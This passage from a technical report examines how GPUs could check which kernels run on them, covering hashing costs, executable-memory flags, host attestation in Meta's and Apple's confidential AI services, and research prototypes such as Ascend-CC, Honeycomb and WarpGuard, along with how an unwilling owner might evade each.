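| CUDA library and user-mode driver | PTX, SASS, launch parameters, and the line of the program that requests the launch | Anyone who can change the program's files | Yes, by a software release |
| Kernel-mode driver | Setup and memory requests; kernels only if NVIDIA reroutes them | A host administrator | Yes, by a driver release |
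| GSP firmware | Management requests; kernels only if NVIDIA reroutes them | NVIDIA; an owner could also load older firmware or copy code past the GSP | Yes, but the cores would still run unchecked code |
| SEC2 | Probably the launch parameters in confidential mode; it might also read the SASS | NVIDIA; an owner could also leave confidential mode | Perhaps, but the cores would still run unchecked code |
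| Launch hardware | Address of the SASS, thread counts, address of the arguments | Nobody, unless the design includes an off switch | Probably not |
| Instruction fetch | Every instruction | Whoever controls the bits that mark memory as code | No |

### Checking at load time and at run time

A load-time check examines a kernel once, before its first launch. It checks the complete SASS, either by comparing its hash with an approved value or by verifying a signature. A run-time check happens at each launch or while the kernel is running.

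Time is the main reason to hash kernels only once. Suppose a kernel contains 200 KB of machine code and the checking processor can hash 1 GB per second:

200,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000,000 bytes per second = 0.0002 seconds, or 0.2 milliseconds

Nobody would notice this delay when a program loads a kernel. But a GPU usually begins running a kernel within several microseconds of its launch, according to *Microsecond-scale Dynamic Validation of Idempotency for GPU Kernels* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The hash would take far longer than that, at 0.2 milliseconds, or 200 microseconds. A processor that hashed ten times as fast would still need 20 microseconds.

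Han and colleagues also give total hashing times for the 547 kernels they studied, which came from benchmark programs and AI software and were launched 18,217 times in all. If every kernel were 200 KB, hashing each one once would take about 0.11 seconds, and hashing at every launch would take about 3.6 seconds. The difference was greatest for FasterTransformer, software for running language models, which launched 50 kernels a total of 10,000 times. Hashing each kernel once would take 0.01 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for hashing at every launch. Training runs launch the same kernels far more often than this.

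Even hashing each kernel only once could be slow if a program loaded all its kernels at the start. PyTorch's 27,987 kernels would take 5.6 seconds to hash at 200 KB each. But the driver now normally loads a kernel only when it is first launched, so the check would cover only the kernels that the program uses.

A check at each launch is still possible if it examines less. Han and colleagues built a tool that determines whether the GPU can safely interrupt a particular launch and restart it. The tool analyses the machine code in advance, and at launch it examines only the arguments and thread counts. It finished within 5 microseconds for each of the 18,217 launches and slowed the applications by less than 1%. A security check could similarly hash the code at load time and do a quick lookup of the address and parameters at launch.

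Neither step covers what happens after the kernel starts. Lindenmeier and colleagues point to earlier research in which a memory bug let an attacker redirect a running kernel to instructions elsewhere in its own code. The code had not changed, so its hash was still correct. Their system therefore records the path each group of 32 threads takes through a kernel and compares it with the paths the code allows. NVIDIA GPUs have no publicly available hardware for recording these paths, so the system inserts extra instructions into the kernel, which slow it down. The records stay in ordinary GPU memory until the system sends them to the host, and a compromised kernel could alter them before then. The researchers suggest that future GPUs could write the records directly to protected memory.

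Path records help a cooperating owner detect a hijacked kernel. They are less useful against an adversarial owner, who writes the kernels and doesn't need to hijack them.

### Memory that is both writable and executable

Hashing a kernel only once is safe if its code can't change afterwards and the chip can't run any other code. NVIDIA GPUs guarantee neither, because their memory has no execute-permission bit, as Lindenmeier and colleagues wrote in July 2026. The cores will run instructions from any memory that a program can write to.

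A load-time check shows only that certain bytes were at a certain address at a certain moment. If the memory stays writable, the code may change after the processor checks it. The cores may also run instructions from a region that nobody submitted for checking. Either way, the record of approved hashes would look normal. The monitoring system built by Lindenmeier and colleagues also has this weakness, because it hashes each kernel once and reuses the result. They treat injected code as outside the system's scope.

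A GPU, like a CPU, divides its memory into pages and keeps a table that gives the physical location of each one. Each entry also contains flags that restrict how programs may use the page. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes the format on recent NVIDIA GPUs, where pages are 4 KB, 64 KB or 2 MB. The notable flags it lists mark a page as read-only, set its privilege level and show whether it is in GPU memory or host memory. The driver could use the read-only flag to prevent kernels from overwriting approved code, but the cores would still run code from other, writable pages.

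Some other GPUs have the missing flag, which marks memory pages as executable. AMD's Linux driver, as copied in Google's *amdgpu vm*, defines separate bits for readable, writable and executable pages. The executable bit has the comment "VI only", which apparently refers to AMD's Volcanic Islands chips from the mid-2010s, so newer AMD chips may handle it differently.

The usual rule is "write xor execute": a page may be writable or executable, but never both. The hardware applies the rule whenever a core fetches an instruction or any part of the chip writes to memory. Lindenmeier and colleagues recommend it for future GPUs and say it would make code injection "structurally impossible".

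That is a fair claim for their robot, because they trust the driver that sets the flags. But an adversarial owner controls the driver. According to a comment in Google's copy of the AMD code, the operating-system kernel driver manages the GPU's page tables. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's design is similar. The host's memory-management driver sends the GPU commands that write page-table entries, so an owner who controlled that driver could mark any page as executable.

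To constrain such an owner, the chip would have to let only its own signed firmware set the execute flag, and only after that firmware had checked the code. *GPUBreach* notes that the page tables are in GPU memory, so the chip would also have to prevent the host, the copy engines and the customer's kernels from changing the tables' entries directly.

### A minimum design

These requirements can be combined into a procedure for loading a kernel. The GSP or SEC2 could do the checking, as long as it runs signed firmware.

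1. The driver copies the SASS into an area of GPU memory reserved for code.
2. The checking processor makes the area read-only for everything else, including the host and the copy engines.
3. It hashes the SASS and verifies a signature or looks up the hash in an allowlist.
4. If the kernel passes, the processor marks its pages as executable and adds its starting address to the launch hardware's table.
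5. Before anyone can write to the area again, the processor removes the execute permission and the table entry.

The processor has to close the area before it computes the hash. Otherwise the code could change between the check and the launch.

In confidential mode, the H100 already has a protected memory region, but that region protects the customer from the host. Once the compute cores have used it, the chip blocks them from all memory outside it. The customer's kernels can still write inside the region, so this protection doesn't separate code from data. A minimum design would add that separation.

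To verify signatures, the chip needs a public key that the owner can't replace. The driver supplies the public key for the GSP firmware, so the FSP must already have something permanent to check that key against. Otherwise, anyone could supply their own key and a matching signature. For kernels, NVIDIA could store a hash of the right key in the fuses of new chips, and include the key in the signed firmware on existing chips. The matching secret key would be kept outside the chip, and whoever held it would decide which kernels could run.

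When torch.compile generates a kernel on the customer's machine through just-in-time (JIT) compilation, nobody can sign that kernel in advance. Lindenmeier and colleagues leave JIT code to future work because their system compares each kernel with a reference prepared beforehand. One option is to refuse JIT output, but that would disable a widely used PyTorch feature. Another is to have an approved compiler sign its output in a protected environment, where the owner cannot alter the compiler or obtain its signing key. Approving the PTX instead would require a trusted translation from PTX to SASS, since the machine code can change with each driver version.

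The check needs rollback protection, because an owner could otherwise avoid it by installing firmware that predates it and still has a valid signature. The usual defence is a minimum version number that the chip stores permanently and can only raise, for example by blowing fuses. NVIDIA's GPUs already support firmware revocation, so part of this mechanism exists.

Allowlists need similar protection, because an owner might keep using an old list that still includes a withdrawn kernel. Each chip has a limited number of fuses, so they are a poor way to track a list that changes every week. The lists could expire instead, but the chip would then need a clock that the owner can't set, or regular contact with whoever issues the lists.

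The designers also have to decide what the chip does with an unsigned kernel. Refusing to run it gives the strongest control, but the signer would then have to approve every new kernel before a researcher could test it. The chip could instead run the kernel and add its hash to a protected register, as measured boot does with firmware.

An inspector would also need a list of the individual hashes, since the final value alone isn't enough to identify which kernels ran. The list could stay in ordinary memory, because the inspector can recompute the register's value from it and detect any missing or altered entry. Recording kernels this way would let developers run what they like. The same memory rule is still necessary, because the record would be incomplete if a kernel could bypass the checking processor.

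Existing software makes non-executable memory a difficult default. The developers of Panfrost, a Linux driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, added a way to mark memory as non-executable because code on these chips can't cross a 16 MB boundary. But according to *drm/panfrost*, existing programs assumed that all their memory was executable, so the developers kept that as the default and made the restriction optional.

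NVIDIA could do the same and let each customer choose the stricter mode. Cooperating owners would turn it on, but an inspector would need proof that an adversarial owner had also turned it on and had not turned it off between inspections. The attestation report would therefore have to include the setting, and the chip would have to keep a permanent record of any change to it.

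## Can measuring the host computer's software fill the gap?

NVIDIA would have to supply new firmware, and probably new hardware, before a GPU could check kernels in that way. The closest option today is to measure the software on the host computer. Ordinary kernels come from the host, so someone who knows all the software there, and knows that no other software can get in, also knows where those kernels come from.

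A confidential virtual machine makes this possible, because the CPU signs a report on what the machine's encrypted memory contained when it started. The memory holds only a few small programs at that point, so each program has to check the next one before running it.

### From the launch measurement to the key

Meta runs a chain of this kind for WhatsApp. Its Private Processing service uses AI models to summarise users' encrypted messages without letting Meta read them, and it runs on AMD processors and H100 GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes how each virtual machine starts:

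1. A security processor inside the AMD CPU hashes the virtual machine's firmware, its operating-system kernel, the options passed to that kernel, and the initrd, a small temporary file system that holds the first programs to run. The result is the launch digest.
2. The initrd contains the expected hash of the main disk image and checks the disk against it. Because the launch digest covers the initrd, it also fixes the contents of the disk.
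3. The virtual machine requests an attestation report from the GPU and compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. If a check fails, the virtual machine shuts down.
4. A loader on the disk checks the container, a package holding the AI software and its libraries, against a hash that Meta has logged publicly.

Intel's TDX records the chain a little differently. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, one register holds the firmware's measurement, and a separate set of registers records the rest of the start-up. Customers can extend the last register in that set with measurements of their own software.

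The disk image includes NVIDIA's driver, which GPU attestation doesn't cover. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security firm CENSUS tested TDX with an H100 on Google Cloud and recommended covering the driver from the CPU side. One way is dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks each block of a disk against a tree of hashes as the computer reads it. The ready-made kernels in cuBLAS and PyTorch are also on the disk or in the container, so the same hashes cover them.

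The CPU and the GPU sign separate reports, so an attacker could pair a report from a properly configured virtual machine with one from a GPU in another building. Intel's service for appraising both together did not yet work on Google Cloud, so CENSUS linked the reports itself. The client sends a random number to a server inside the virtual machine. The server creates a new key pair and certificate, and the CPU's report includes the random number and a hash of that certificate. The client then requests the GPU's result over a connection secured by the same certificate. Only the measured virtual machine has the certificate's secret key, so the result must have come through that machine.

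The code that checks the GPU is part of the measured image, and a virtual machine with that image would have shut down if the GPU had failed the check. Meta's phones therefore don't need the GPU's report.

So far nothing prevents the machine's owner from running different software. The check has more force when the virtual machine must pass it to get a secret it needs, such as the key to an encrypted container or model. In the system Red Hat describes, software in the virtual machine sends the CPU's and the GPU's evidence together to an external key broker. A verification service checks the CPU evidence itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA and applies the operator's policy to both results. The broker releases the key only if both pass.

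The virtual machine could also generate the key itself and lock it to its own measurements. CENSUS points out that this keeps working when the network is down, but that nobody outside can revoke the key.

### Private Cloud Compute and its public log

A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which hashes are good. If the company running a service supplies that list privately, it can add the hash of a version of its software that spies on users at any time, or show one customer a different list from the one it shows everyone else.

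Apple addressed this in Private Cloud Compute, which launched in 2024 on servers with Apple's own chips and handles the Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, all code that can run on a server must be on a list that Apple has signed, and the chip's security processor loads the list so that nothing can change it while the server is running. The servers have no remote login or debugging tools, and programs on them can't generate and execute new code.

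Apple also enters the measurements of every production release in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no undetected removals. An iPhone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple could still write a version that spies on users, but phones would not send it anything until Apple had published its measurements.

Such logs commonly use a Merkle tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, then signs it. To prove that one entry is among a million, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Anyone who kept an older signed hash can also demand proof that the newer tree still contains all the old entries.

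Apple promises to release each software image within 90 days of logging it, so phones may accept a version for weeks before outsiders can examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that researchers can then use to check the log's consistency, download the programs, start a release on a Mac and run requests through demonstration models. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to study the rest as machine code.

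In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where the models run on NVIDIA GPUs. The new servers combine NVIDIA's confidential mode with Intel's TDX and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data if compromised must be attested through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the machines Google provides.

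The design of a standard confidential virtual machine assumes that the software underneath it is hostile and leaves that software unmeasured. Apple includes that software in what it measures and publishes, because it doesn't want to rely on TDX alone to keep intruders out. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built an open-source version of this layer for outsiders to inspect. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

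Meta's log is simpler. Cloudflare keeps it as a plain list, without a Merkle tree, and signs each entry. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), which lists findings from the security firm's review, notes that this design depends on one central party being honest. Meta logs hashes of its models and system prompts but keeps their contents private.

### Where the chain breaks

Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system before launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one case, the virtual machine read a settings file after the CPU had taken its measurement. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that an insider at Meta could have used those settings to load malicious code while attestation still passed. The servers that ran models on GPUs also did not verify the GPUs' attestation. Before launch,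 Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems, partly fixed four, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

Interpreters cause a similar problem. A hash of the Python program is the same whatever script Python runs. The measured disk's hash covers any scripts stored there, but not a script that arrives later over the network. Model files can contain code too. Python's pickle format, which AI developers have often used to save weights, can include instructions that run when a program opens the file. Trail of Bits found that Meta's servers loaded models in this format. Meta now uses safetensors, which is designed to store weights without any code.

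Software in the virtual machine could hash each piece of code that arrives after boot, before running it, and add the hash to one of the registers that TDX provides. A malicious script can't remove its hash from that record, but if it gains administrator rights, it can load further code without recording it. A verifier who finds one unknown entry therefore can't rely on anything recorded after it. Meta chose a stricter rule, under which the virtual machine loads its container once, when it starts, and has to restart to load a different version.

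Attestation can miss software installed through a remote login. In a demonstration by Red Hat, the user logs in to a running container, installs an extra package from the internet and then requests an attestation token. The token's status is "affirming" for both the CPU and the GPU. Its score for the file system is 0, outside the range of 2 to 31 that counts as a positive verdict, but this doesn't change the overall status. The installed package had no effect on the verdict because the evidence describes what the virtual machine started with. Red Hat warns that the setting that allows this token request is unsafe for production. Apple and Meta both removed remote logins from their production systems.

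JIT compilation is harder to deal with because the kernels don't exist when the CPU takes its measurement. A verifier who knows the image still knows which compiler will produce them, so nobody has to approve and sign each kernel. But the compiler's output also depends on its input. If a server reads a model's description from an unmeasured file, the same image can generate kernels for quite different models.

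Apple's rule against running newly generated code would not be enough on a machine with an NVIDIA GPU, because it governs what the CPU executes, and the CPU handles GPU machine code as ordinary data. One solution may be for servers to load GPU kernels that were compiled in advance and logged, instead of generating new ones. Alongside containers and models, Meta's log has a category for the "LLM runtime kernel cache", which presumably holds such kernels.

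Someone also has to examine the image that the measurement identifies. CENSUS could reproduce the measurement of Google's virtual-machine firmware with a tool from Google, but Google did not provide the source code. CENSUS also could not rebuild Intel's TDX module to check its hash. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not rebuild Meta's images and rated this a serious problem.

Publishing the code helps but doesn't make it correct. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an outside researcher used Apple's tools to find a serious flaw in the software that sets up PCC servers, and that Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

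Google Cloud also warns of a known fault that can make GPU attestation report a mismatch in measurement record 9, and tells customers to stop the virtual machine completely and start it again. The restart takes a customer a few minutes, but an inspector who saw the mismatch would have to decide whether the owner was cheating.

### Who the proof serves

In each of these systems, the person who wants the proof has data the machine needs. WhatsApp users have their messages, and a hospital renting GPUs has its patient records. Google's Confidential Space lets several organisations pool such data on H100s without showing it to each other or to Google. Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in *Verifiable, private AI* that Confidential Space is designed so that others don't have to trust the workload's operator. Intel can verify the environment independently before anyone's keys are released. An operator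 who ran a different image would not receive the data.

A state that trains its own model on its own chips already has the data, the weights and the code. It can do without the confidential virtual machine, because the GPU does not require a measured host. If an inspector asked for reports, the state could produce genuine ones from a few machines running an approved image while its other machines trained something else.

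In the procedure that CENSUS tested, the client uploads its workload last, after both attestations. That order suits a customer, who knows what the workload is and only wants a safe place to run it. An inspector needs to know what the workload is, and the same reports would show only that the GPU was ready to run one.

The measurement constrains the owner only if the chip or an outside party withholds something the owner needs. The GPU could block kernels from launching until it received a fresh, signed approval of the host's measurements, but NVIDIA would have to add that requirement and make it impossible to switch off. A cloud company could set a similar condition for its customers today by attaching GPUs only to virtual machines with approved measurements. It would not have to read the customers' data, but it would have to examine the virtual machine images or trust someone who had.

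The owner also has the hardware in its own building and could try published physical attacks on CPU memory encryption, which the AMD and Intel designs do not fully prevent.

The method would be even harder to apply to large training runs. In May 2026, Red Hat's system allowed only one confidential GPU per container, and the H100 machines in Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* have one GPU each. Meta notes that the direct links between Hopper GPUs carry data unencrypted. Services that spread their work over many servers have the servers attest to one another. Google describes trust passing from one server to the next in Private AI Compute, which runs on its own TPU chips. An inspector could rely on a similar arrangement for a training cluster, but only if every machine ran measured software and refused connections from any that didn't.

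## What have prototypes that check GPU programs achieved?

Measuring the host shows where kernels should come from, but the chip still runs them without checking them. Several research teams have built systems that examine the kernels themselves. Some check that the code on the chip is exactly the code someone approved. Others analyse the code and run it only if it has a certain property, such as never writing outside its own area of memory. The most demanding systems monitor a running kernel for behaviour that its code should not allow.

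### Proving which kernel is on the chip

In 2018, Volos, Vaswani and Bruno designed Graviton, which has a modified command processor, for cloud customers who want to use a GPU without trusting the host's driver. The customer's program runs in an enclave, an area of memory that Intel's SGX feature shields from all other software on the computer. According to *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), Graviton's added hardware tracks which customer owns each page of GPU memory, so a hostile driver can't give one customer's pages to another. *ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) lists "single task attestation" among Graviton's features, meaning the GPU can certify one piece of work at a time. Because Graviton was emulated, it shows what a command processor would need to do but not how fast a finished chip would do it.

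Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) built *SAGE* for NVIDIA's A100, which predates NVIDIA's measured boot. SAGE needs no new hardware and no secret key inside the chip. A small program on the GPU computes a checksum over its own code. A verifier in an SGX enclave on the host sends the program a fresh random number for each of the GPU's multiprocessors, computes the correct checksum independently and times the response.

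The timing matters because a tampered program could still give the right answer by reading from a clean copy of the original code while computing the checksum. But redirecting the reads takes extra instructions, and SAGE leaves no spare capacity for them because its program occupies every multiprocessor and as many registers as it can. An attacker who needs one more register has to use shared memory, which takes about 30 clock cycles to reach instead of four. The answer then arrives late, and the verifier rejects it.

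Once the GPU passes, the trusted program hashes the customer's kernel, agrees on a key with the verifier and starts the kernel. From then on the GPU accepts only commands authenticated with that key.

The proof depends on the verifier accurately estimating the fastest possible answer. Ivanov and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the GPU's exact model, core count and clock speed, and that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum program. They also trust the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime, which run outside the enclave, so an adversarial owner could replace them. SAGE checks one kernel in one session, so it cannot show what the GPU ran earlier.

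### Ascend-CC: checking a whole model in firmware

Outsiders can't rewrite NVIDIA's firmware, but Dhar and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich could change the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A. The chip, which Huawei calls a neural processing unit (NPU), has 32 cores for neural-network arithmetic and four general-purpose CPU cores for other tasks. The team's system, Ascend-CC, checks all of a model's kernels, which Huawei calls operators, before the model starts, and needed no new circuits.

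The design serves three parties who don't trust one another. The model provider owns the model, the data provider has private data to feed into it, and the cloud provider owns the machine. All the software on the host may be hostile, including the driver, and the design doesn't use a confidential virtual machine. The parties have to trust only the NPU.

Each provider first agrees on a secret key with the NPU. The NPU's part in this exchange depends on a root key from its manufacture and on the measurement of its firmware, so a provider can tell whether it is dealing with a genuine chip and which firmware version the chip is running. For a model with three operators, the check then works like this:

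1. The model provider encrypts the weights and the operators, and attaches an authentication code to each. It also computes one code over all three operators in order. The host receives everything, and the data provider receives only the code for the sequence.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the NPU and chooses an address for each operator, for example 0x10, 0x20 and 0x30. It then writes a queue of tasks, each containing the address of the operator it will start.
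3. The host sends the three addresses to the data provider. Using its own key, the data provider computes one code over the addresses and another over the model provider's sequence code, and returns both.
4. The host asks the NPU to run the model. The NPU's task scheduler, which is partly firmware, cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue.
5. The scheduler reads the starting addresses from the queue and computes their code. If the result differs from the data provider's, it stops.
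6. A program inside the firmware decrypts the operators, checks each one and recomputes the code for the whole sequence. If everything matches, it decrypts the weights and the model runs.

Without these steps, a hostile host could add a task that copies the model's weights into the results, or point a task at the wrong operator. Either change would alter the list of addresses. The host also can't swap an operator after the check, because it has lost access to the memory by then. When the model finishes, the NPU encrypts the results with the data provider's key before letting the host read them.

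A firmware update can add a check on the Ascend 910A because the scheduler's firmware receives every request to run a model and passes it to the hardware. On an H100, by contrast, kernels do not pass through the GSP.

The slowdown is smaller for larger models and longer inputs. GPT-Neo, a small language model with 125 million parameters, took between 50% and 71% longer to load, though an ordinary load takes only about a quarter of a second. Each pass through the model took 16% longer with an input of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and 0.91% longer with about 2,000. For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the slowdown was generally below 0.1%. The NPU decrypts the operators and weights only once, and decrypting a prompt takes a tiny fraction of the time a large model needs to process it. Dhar and colleagues sent one request at a time and reported only a small increase with larger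 batches.

They say that training code would not have to change either, but they measured only inference, where the sequence of operators is known in advance. A researcher who altered the model would have to prepare new codes.

The codes cover which operators run, where they are in memory and in what order, but in the published protocol they don't cover a task's other fields, such as the location of its input data. Ascend-CC also doesn't limit what an operator may compute. Dhar and colleagues accept that a dishonest model provider could write an operator that copies the data provider's secrets into the output. Their defence is that only the data provider can decrypt it.

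### Analysing what a kernel can do

Mai and colleagues designed Honeycomb to let customers who don't trust one another share a GPU safely. Before a kernel first runs, Honeycomb proves that the kernel can't access memory it has no right to use. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the kernel or whether anyone has approved it.

The proof works on machine code. Take a kernel that fills a list with 4-byte numbers, using 128 blocks of 256 threads. Each thread writes one number:

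address = start of list + 4 × (block number × 256 + thread number)

Block numbers run from 0 to 127 and thread numbers from 0 to 255. The largest value in the brackets is 127 × 256 + 255 = 32,767, so the kernel writes only within the first 131,072 bytes of the list. Honeycomb's validator recovers this formula from the instructions and works out the limits. These limits hold only if the thread counts are as expected and the list starts far enough from the edge of the customer's memory, so the system checks both at every launch.

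The validator also rejects any kernel that jumps to an address computed at run time, and the code sits in an area that customers' kernels can't write to. A validated kernel therefore can't overwrite its own instructions or jump to instructions that it has written as data. This gives AMD's GPUs a software substitute for the execute-permission bit that NVIDIA's memory lacks.

Mai and colleagues built Honeycomb for the AMD RX 6900 XT, a gaming card. It relies on a confidential virtual machine, the validator and two monitoring programs that stand between the application, the driver and the GPU. The trusted software is about 83,000 lines of code, compared with 1.5 million for the parts of Linux that an ordinary system would have to trust. Neither the compiler nor the GPU driver has to be trusted. The prototype did not yet use AMD's memory protection for the virtual machine containing the GPU driver.

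BERT, a language model, ran 2% slower, and training a small GPT model showed no slowdown. Validating the GPT training program's 73 kernels took 162 milliseconds in total. The 23 test programs ranged from 11% faster to 27% slower, and some of the speedups came from a simpler driver that the team had written. Launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13, so programs that launch many tiny kernels slow down the most.

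The analysis fails when an address depends on a number stored in memory, for example when a kernel reads a position from one list and uses it to look up an entry in another. A developer then has to insert a check into the kernel. Nine of the 19 programs in SPECaccel, a standard set of accelerator benchmarks, contained such lookups. The GPT training program needed 44 inserted checks, mostly for sorting, and 1,529 conditions on its kernels' inputs, many of which a script could generate. Sometimes the compiler had optimised a kernel into a form that the validator couldn't analyse, and the team had to rewrite the source.

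Guardian, the GPU-sharing system that Pavlidakis and colleagues built for NVIDIA chips, changes a kernel's PTX so that every read and write stays within the customer's partition of GPU memory. It doesn't try to prove anything about the kernel. Each partition's size is a power of two, so two extra instructions can keep the lower bits of an address, which give the position within a partition, and replace the upper bits with those of the customer's own partition. A faulty write then lands in the customer's own memory instead of the neighbour's.

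Guardian's faster method of keeping each program within its memory partition slowed PyTorch and Caffe programs by 9% on average. Comparing each address with the partition's limits instead raised running time to about 1.7 times normal. Guardian protects the main kinds of GPU memory but leaves several rarer ones, such as texture memory, to future work. It also depends on a trusted manager process, the only program that can reach the GPU.

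Web browsers already make this kind of property check every day. WebGPU is a standard that lets a web page run programs on the visitor's GPU. The page must send its program in a language called WGSL, not in machine code. The browser rejects programs that break the language's rules and translates the rest for the local GPU, adding code that keeps array positions within bounds. This is close to Guardian's method. Because the browser does the translation itself, it avoids Honeycomb's hardest task, working out the meaning of code that someone else's compiler has already optimised.

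eBPF, a Linux system for loading small programs into the operating-system kernel, has a verifier similar to Honeycomb's validator. Before a program runs, the verifier goes through the program's possible paths and tracks the range of values that each register can hold. It rejects the program if it might read memory it isn't allowed to access, might never finish, or is too complicated to analyse. eBPF developers often have to rewrite correct programs so that the verifier will accept them, as Honeycomb's team did with GPU kernels. Security researchers have also several times exploited bugs in the verifier to take full control of a machine.

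All of these checks limit the damage a program can do to others, but they reveal nothing about its purpose.

### Following a kernel while it runs

Two unrelated systems published in 2026 are both called WarpGuard, and both deal with kernels that a memory bug has diverted from their proper path. The July system, by Lindenmeier and colleagues in work led by NVIDIA staff, is a monitoring system for robots that an attacker might hijack. It records the kernel's path and reports it. The June system, which Igor Santos-Grueiro of the International University of La Rioja describes in *WARPGUARD* (2026), blocks the bad jump before it happens.

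Lindenmeier and colleagues tested their prototype on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small robotics computer with an Ampere-generation GPU. The prototype adds instructions at the start of every basic block, a stretch of code that runs from beginning to end without branching. Each time a group of 32 threads enters a block, one thread writes a 16-byte record for the group, which reduces the number of records by a factor of up to 32. A separate verifier then checks whether the kernel's code allows each step from one block to the next.

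To test it, the team reproduced a published attack in which an overflowing list overwrites a function's return address. The kernel jumped into a function that added 10 to each number instead of 1, and the verifier caught the illegal jump. The team first had to add an unused call to that function so that the system would insert its recording instructions there. An attack that jumped to code without those instructions would presumably leave no record.

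Recording every block made the SPECaccel programs run between 2.4 and 128 times slower, with a mean of 39.3. Recording only the start of each function still made them run a mean of 26.7 times slower. Some of the slowdown comes from testing on small inputs, because the system has to rewrite each kernel before it can follow it. One program normally finished in 0.56 seconds, and rewriting its kernels took 63.7 seconds. The program that slowed by only 2.4 times ran a single kernel 1,000 times over 17.8 seconds.

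The researchers also tested eight image-processing models, which are closer to what a robot would use. Recording every block slowed these models by a factor of 15.5 to 120, while recording only functions slowed them by a factor of 1.9 to 6.9. With only functions recorded, the image classifier ResNet-50 still handled 82 queries per second. That might be enough for a robot, but few companies would accept a twofold slowdown in a data centre.

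Most of the slowdown came from the tools that insert the instructions, since inserting instructions that did nothing slowed programs nearly as much. Dedicated circuits could therefore greatly reduce the slowdown if NVIDIA offered them on its GPUs. Intel and Arm CPUs have circuits that record the path a program takes, and Lindenmeier and colleagues cite systems that use them with overheads below 5%.

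The prototype's identity check is weaker than the design requires. It identifies kernels with FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash built for speed, and an attacker could construct a different kernel with the same hash. The verifier also does not yet automatically check the rules about which kernel may start at each point in the host program. It prints a list of launches for a person to review.

Santos-Grueiro's version checks far fewer places. In 77 compiled CUDA files, he found 51,621 instructions that affect which code runs next. An attacker who corrupts memory can divert only the 1,343 function returns and the 160 jumps to addresses that the program computes, about 3% of the total. Before a protected return, the system compares the destination with an authenticated record from when the function was called. Before a protected jump, it checks the destination against a list of permitted ones, and the kernel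 stops if the check fails.

With NVBit, which Lindenmeier and colleagues also used, programs took roughly nine to ten times as long. The checks caused little of this slowdown, as each component, such as computing the authentication value, added less than 1.3%. Santos-Grueiro also tried patching the machine code directly, which removed most of NVBit's slowdown in two small timing tests. But the patches work only for code that someone has reviewed in advance, and they covered at least one jump or return in 17 of the 59 files he tried. Santos-Grueiro's system can accept JIT-compiled kernels, unlike the NVIDIA-led one, but it doesn't handle malicious kernels, because he assumes that the kernel's author is honest and has only made a mistake.

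ShadowScope, a 2025 research proposal, compares measurable side effects of a running kernel with those of a trusted run. It breaks the trusted run into repeatable pieces, so a change in scheduling or interference from other programs doesn't spoil the whole comparison. A second version would add small checking circuits to the GPU that only a chip maker could build in. Side effects are weaker evidence than a recorded path, because different code can produce similar measurements.

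### What an unwilling owner could do

The table lists the systems whose developers measured the cost on real hardware.

| System | Tested on | Trusted parts | Slowdown | How an adversarial owner could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend-CC | Huawei Ascend 910A | The NPU and its firmware | Under 0.1% for Llama models, up to 16% for a very small model | Act as the model provider and authenticate any operator, or load older firmware |
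| Honeycomb | AMD RX 6900 XT | Confidential virtual machine, validator, two monitors | 2% for BERT, none for training a small GPT model | Start the machine without Honeycomb |
| Guardian | NVIDIA GPUs | Manager process and the host software beneath it | 9% on average | Restore NVIDIA's own libraries |
| WarpGuard (Lindenmeier and colleagues) | NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | Operating system, drivers, CUDA, verifier | 1.9 to 6.9 times for inference when recording functions | Remove the recording instructions |
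| WarpGuard (Santos-Grueiro) | NVIDIA RTX 4070 Laptop | Host program, driver, CUDA, firmware | About 9 to 10 times with NVBit | Launch the original kernel without the checks |

Most of these escapes are easy because the designers aimed to protect someone who wants the check to work, such as a cloud customer or a robot's maker.

Ascend-CC comes closest to constraining an adversarial owner, because the check runs on the chip and the host can't edit the firmware. It would be fast enough, at least for inference with large models. But an inspector would have to take over the model provider's role, so that the NPU ran only sequences the inspector had authenticated. Huawei would also have to remove the ordinary mode, in which the NPU runs whatever the host sends, and block older firmware. A model provider can detect an old version from its measurement, but Dhar and colleagues describe nothing that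 prevents the cloud provider from installing it.

The authentication codes are a further obstacle because the NPU has to hold the same secret key that the inspector would use to approve operators. An owner who extracted that key from an NPU could authenticate any operators on that chip. Digital signatures would remove this risk, since the NPU would need only the inspector's public key.

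## What do the kernels that ran reveal about the AI model?

Suppose NVIDIA built every part of the check that the prototypes lack. A trusted processor would examine each kernel before it ran, no code could avoid this, and an inspector would receive a complete and honest list of hashes. The inspector would then know exactly which programs ran on the chip, but the list would be poor evidence about the AI work they want to understand, such as whether the owner trained a new model or only used an old one.

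### A few kernels do most of the work

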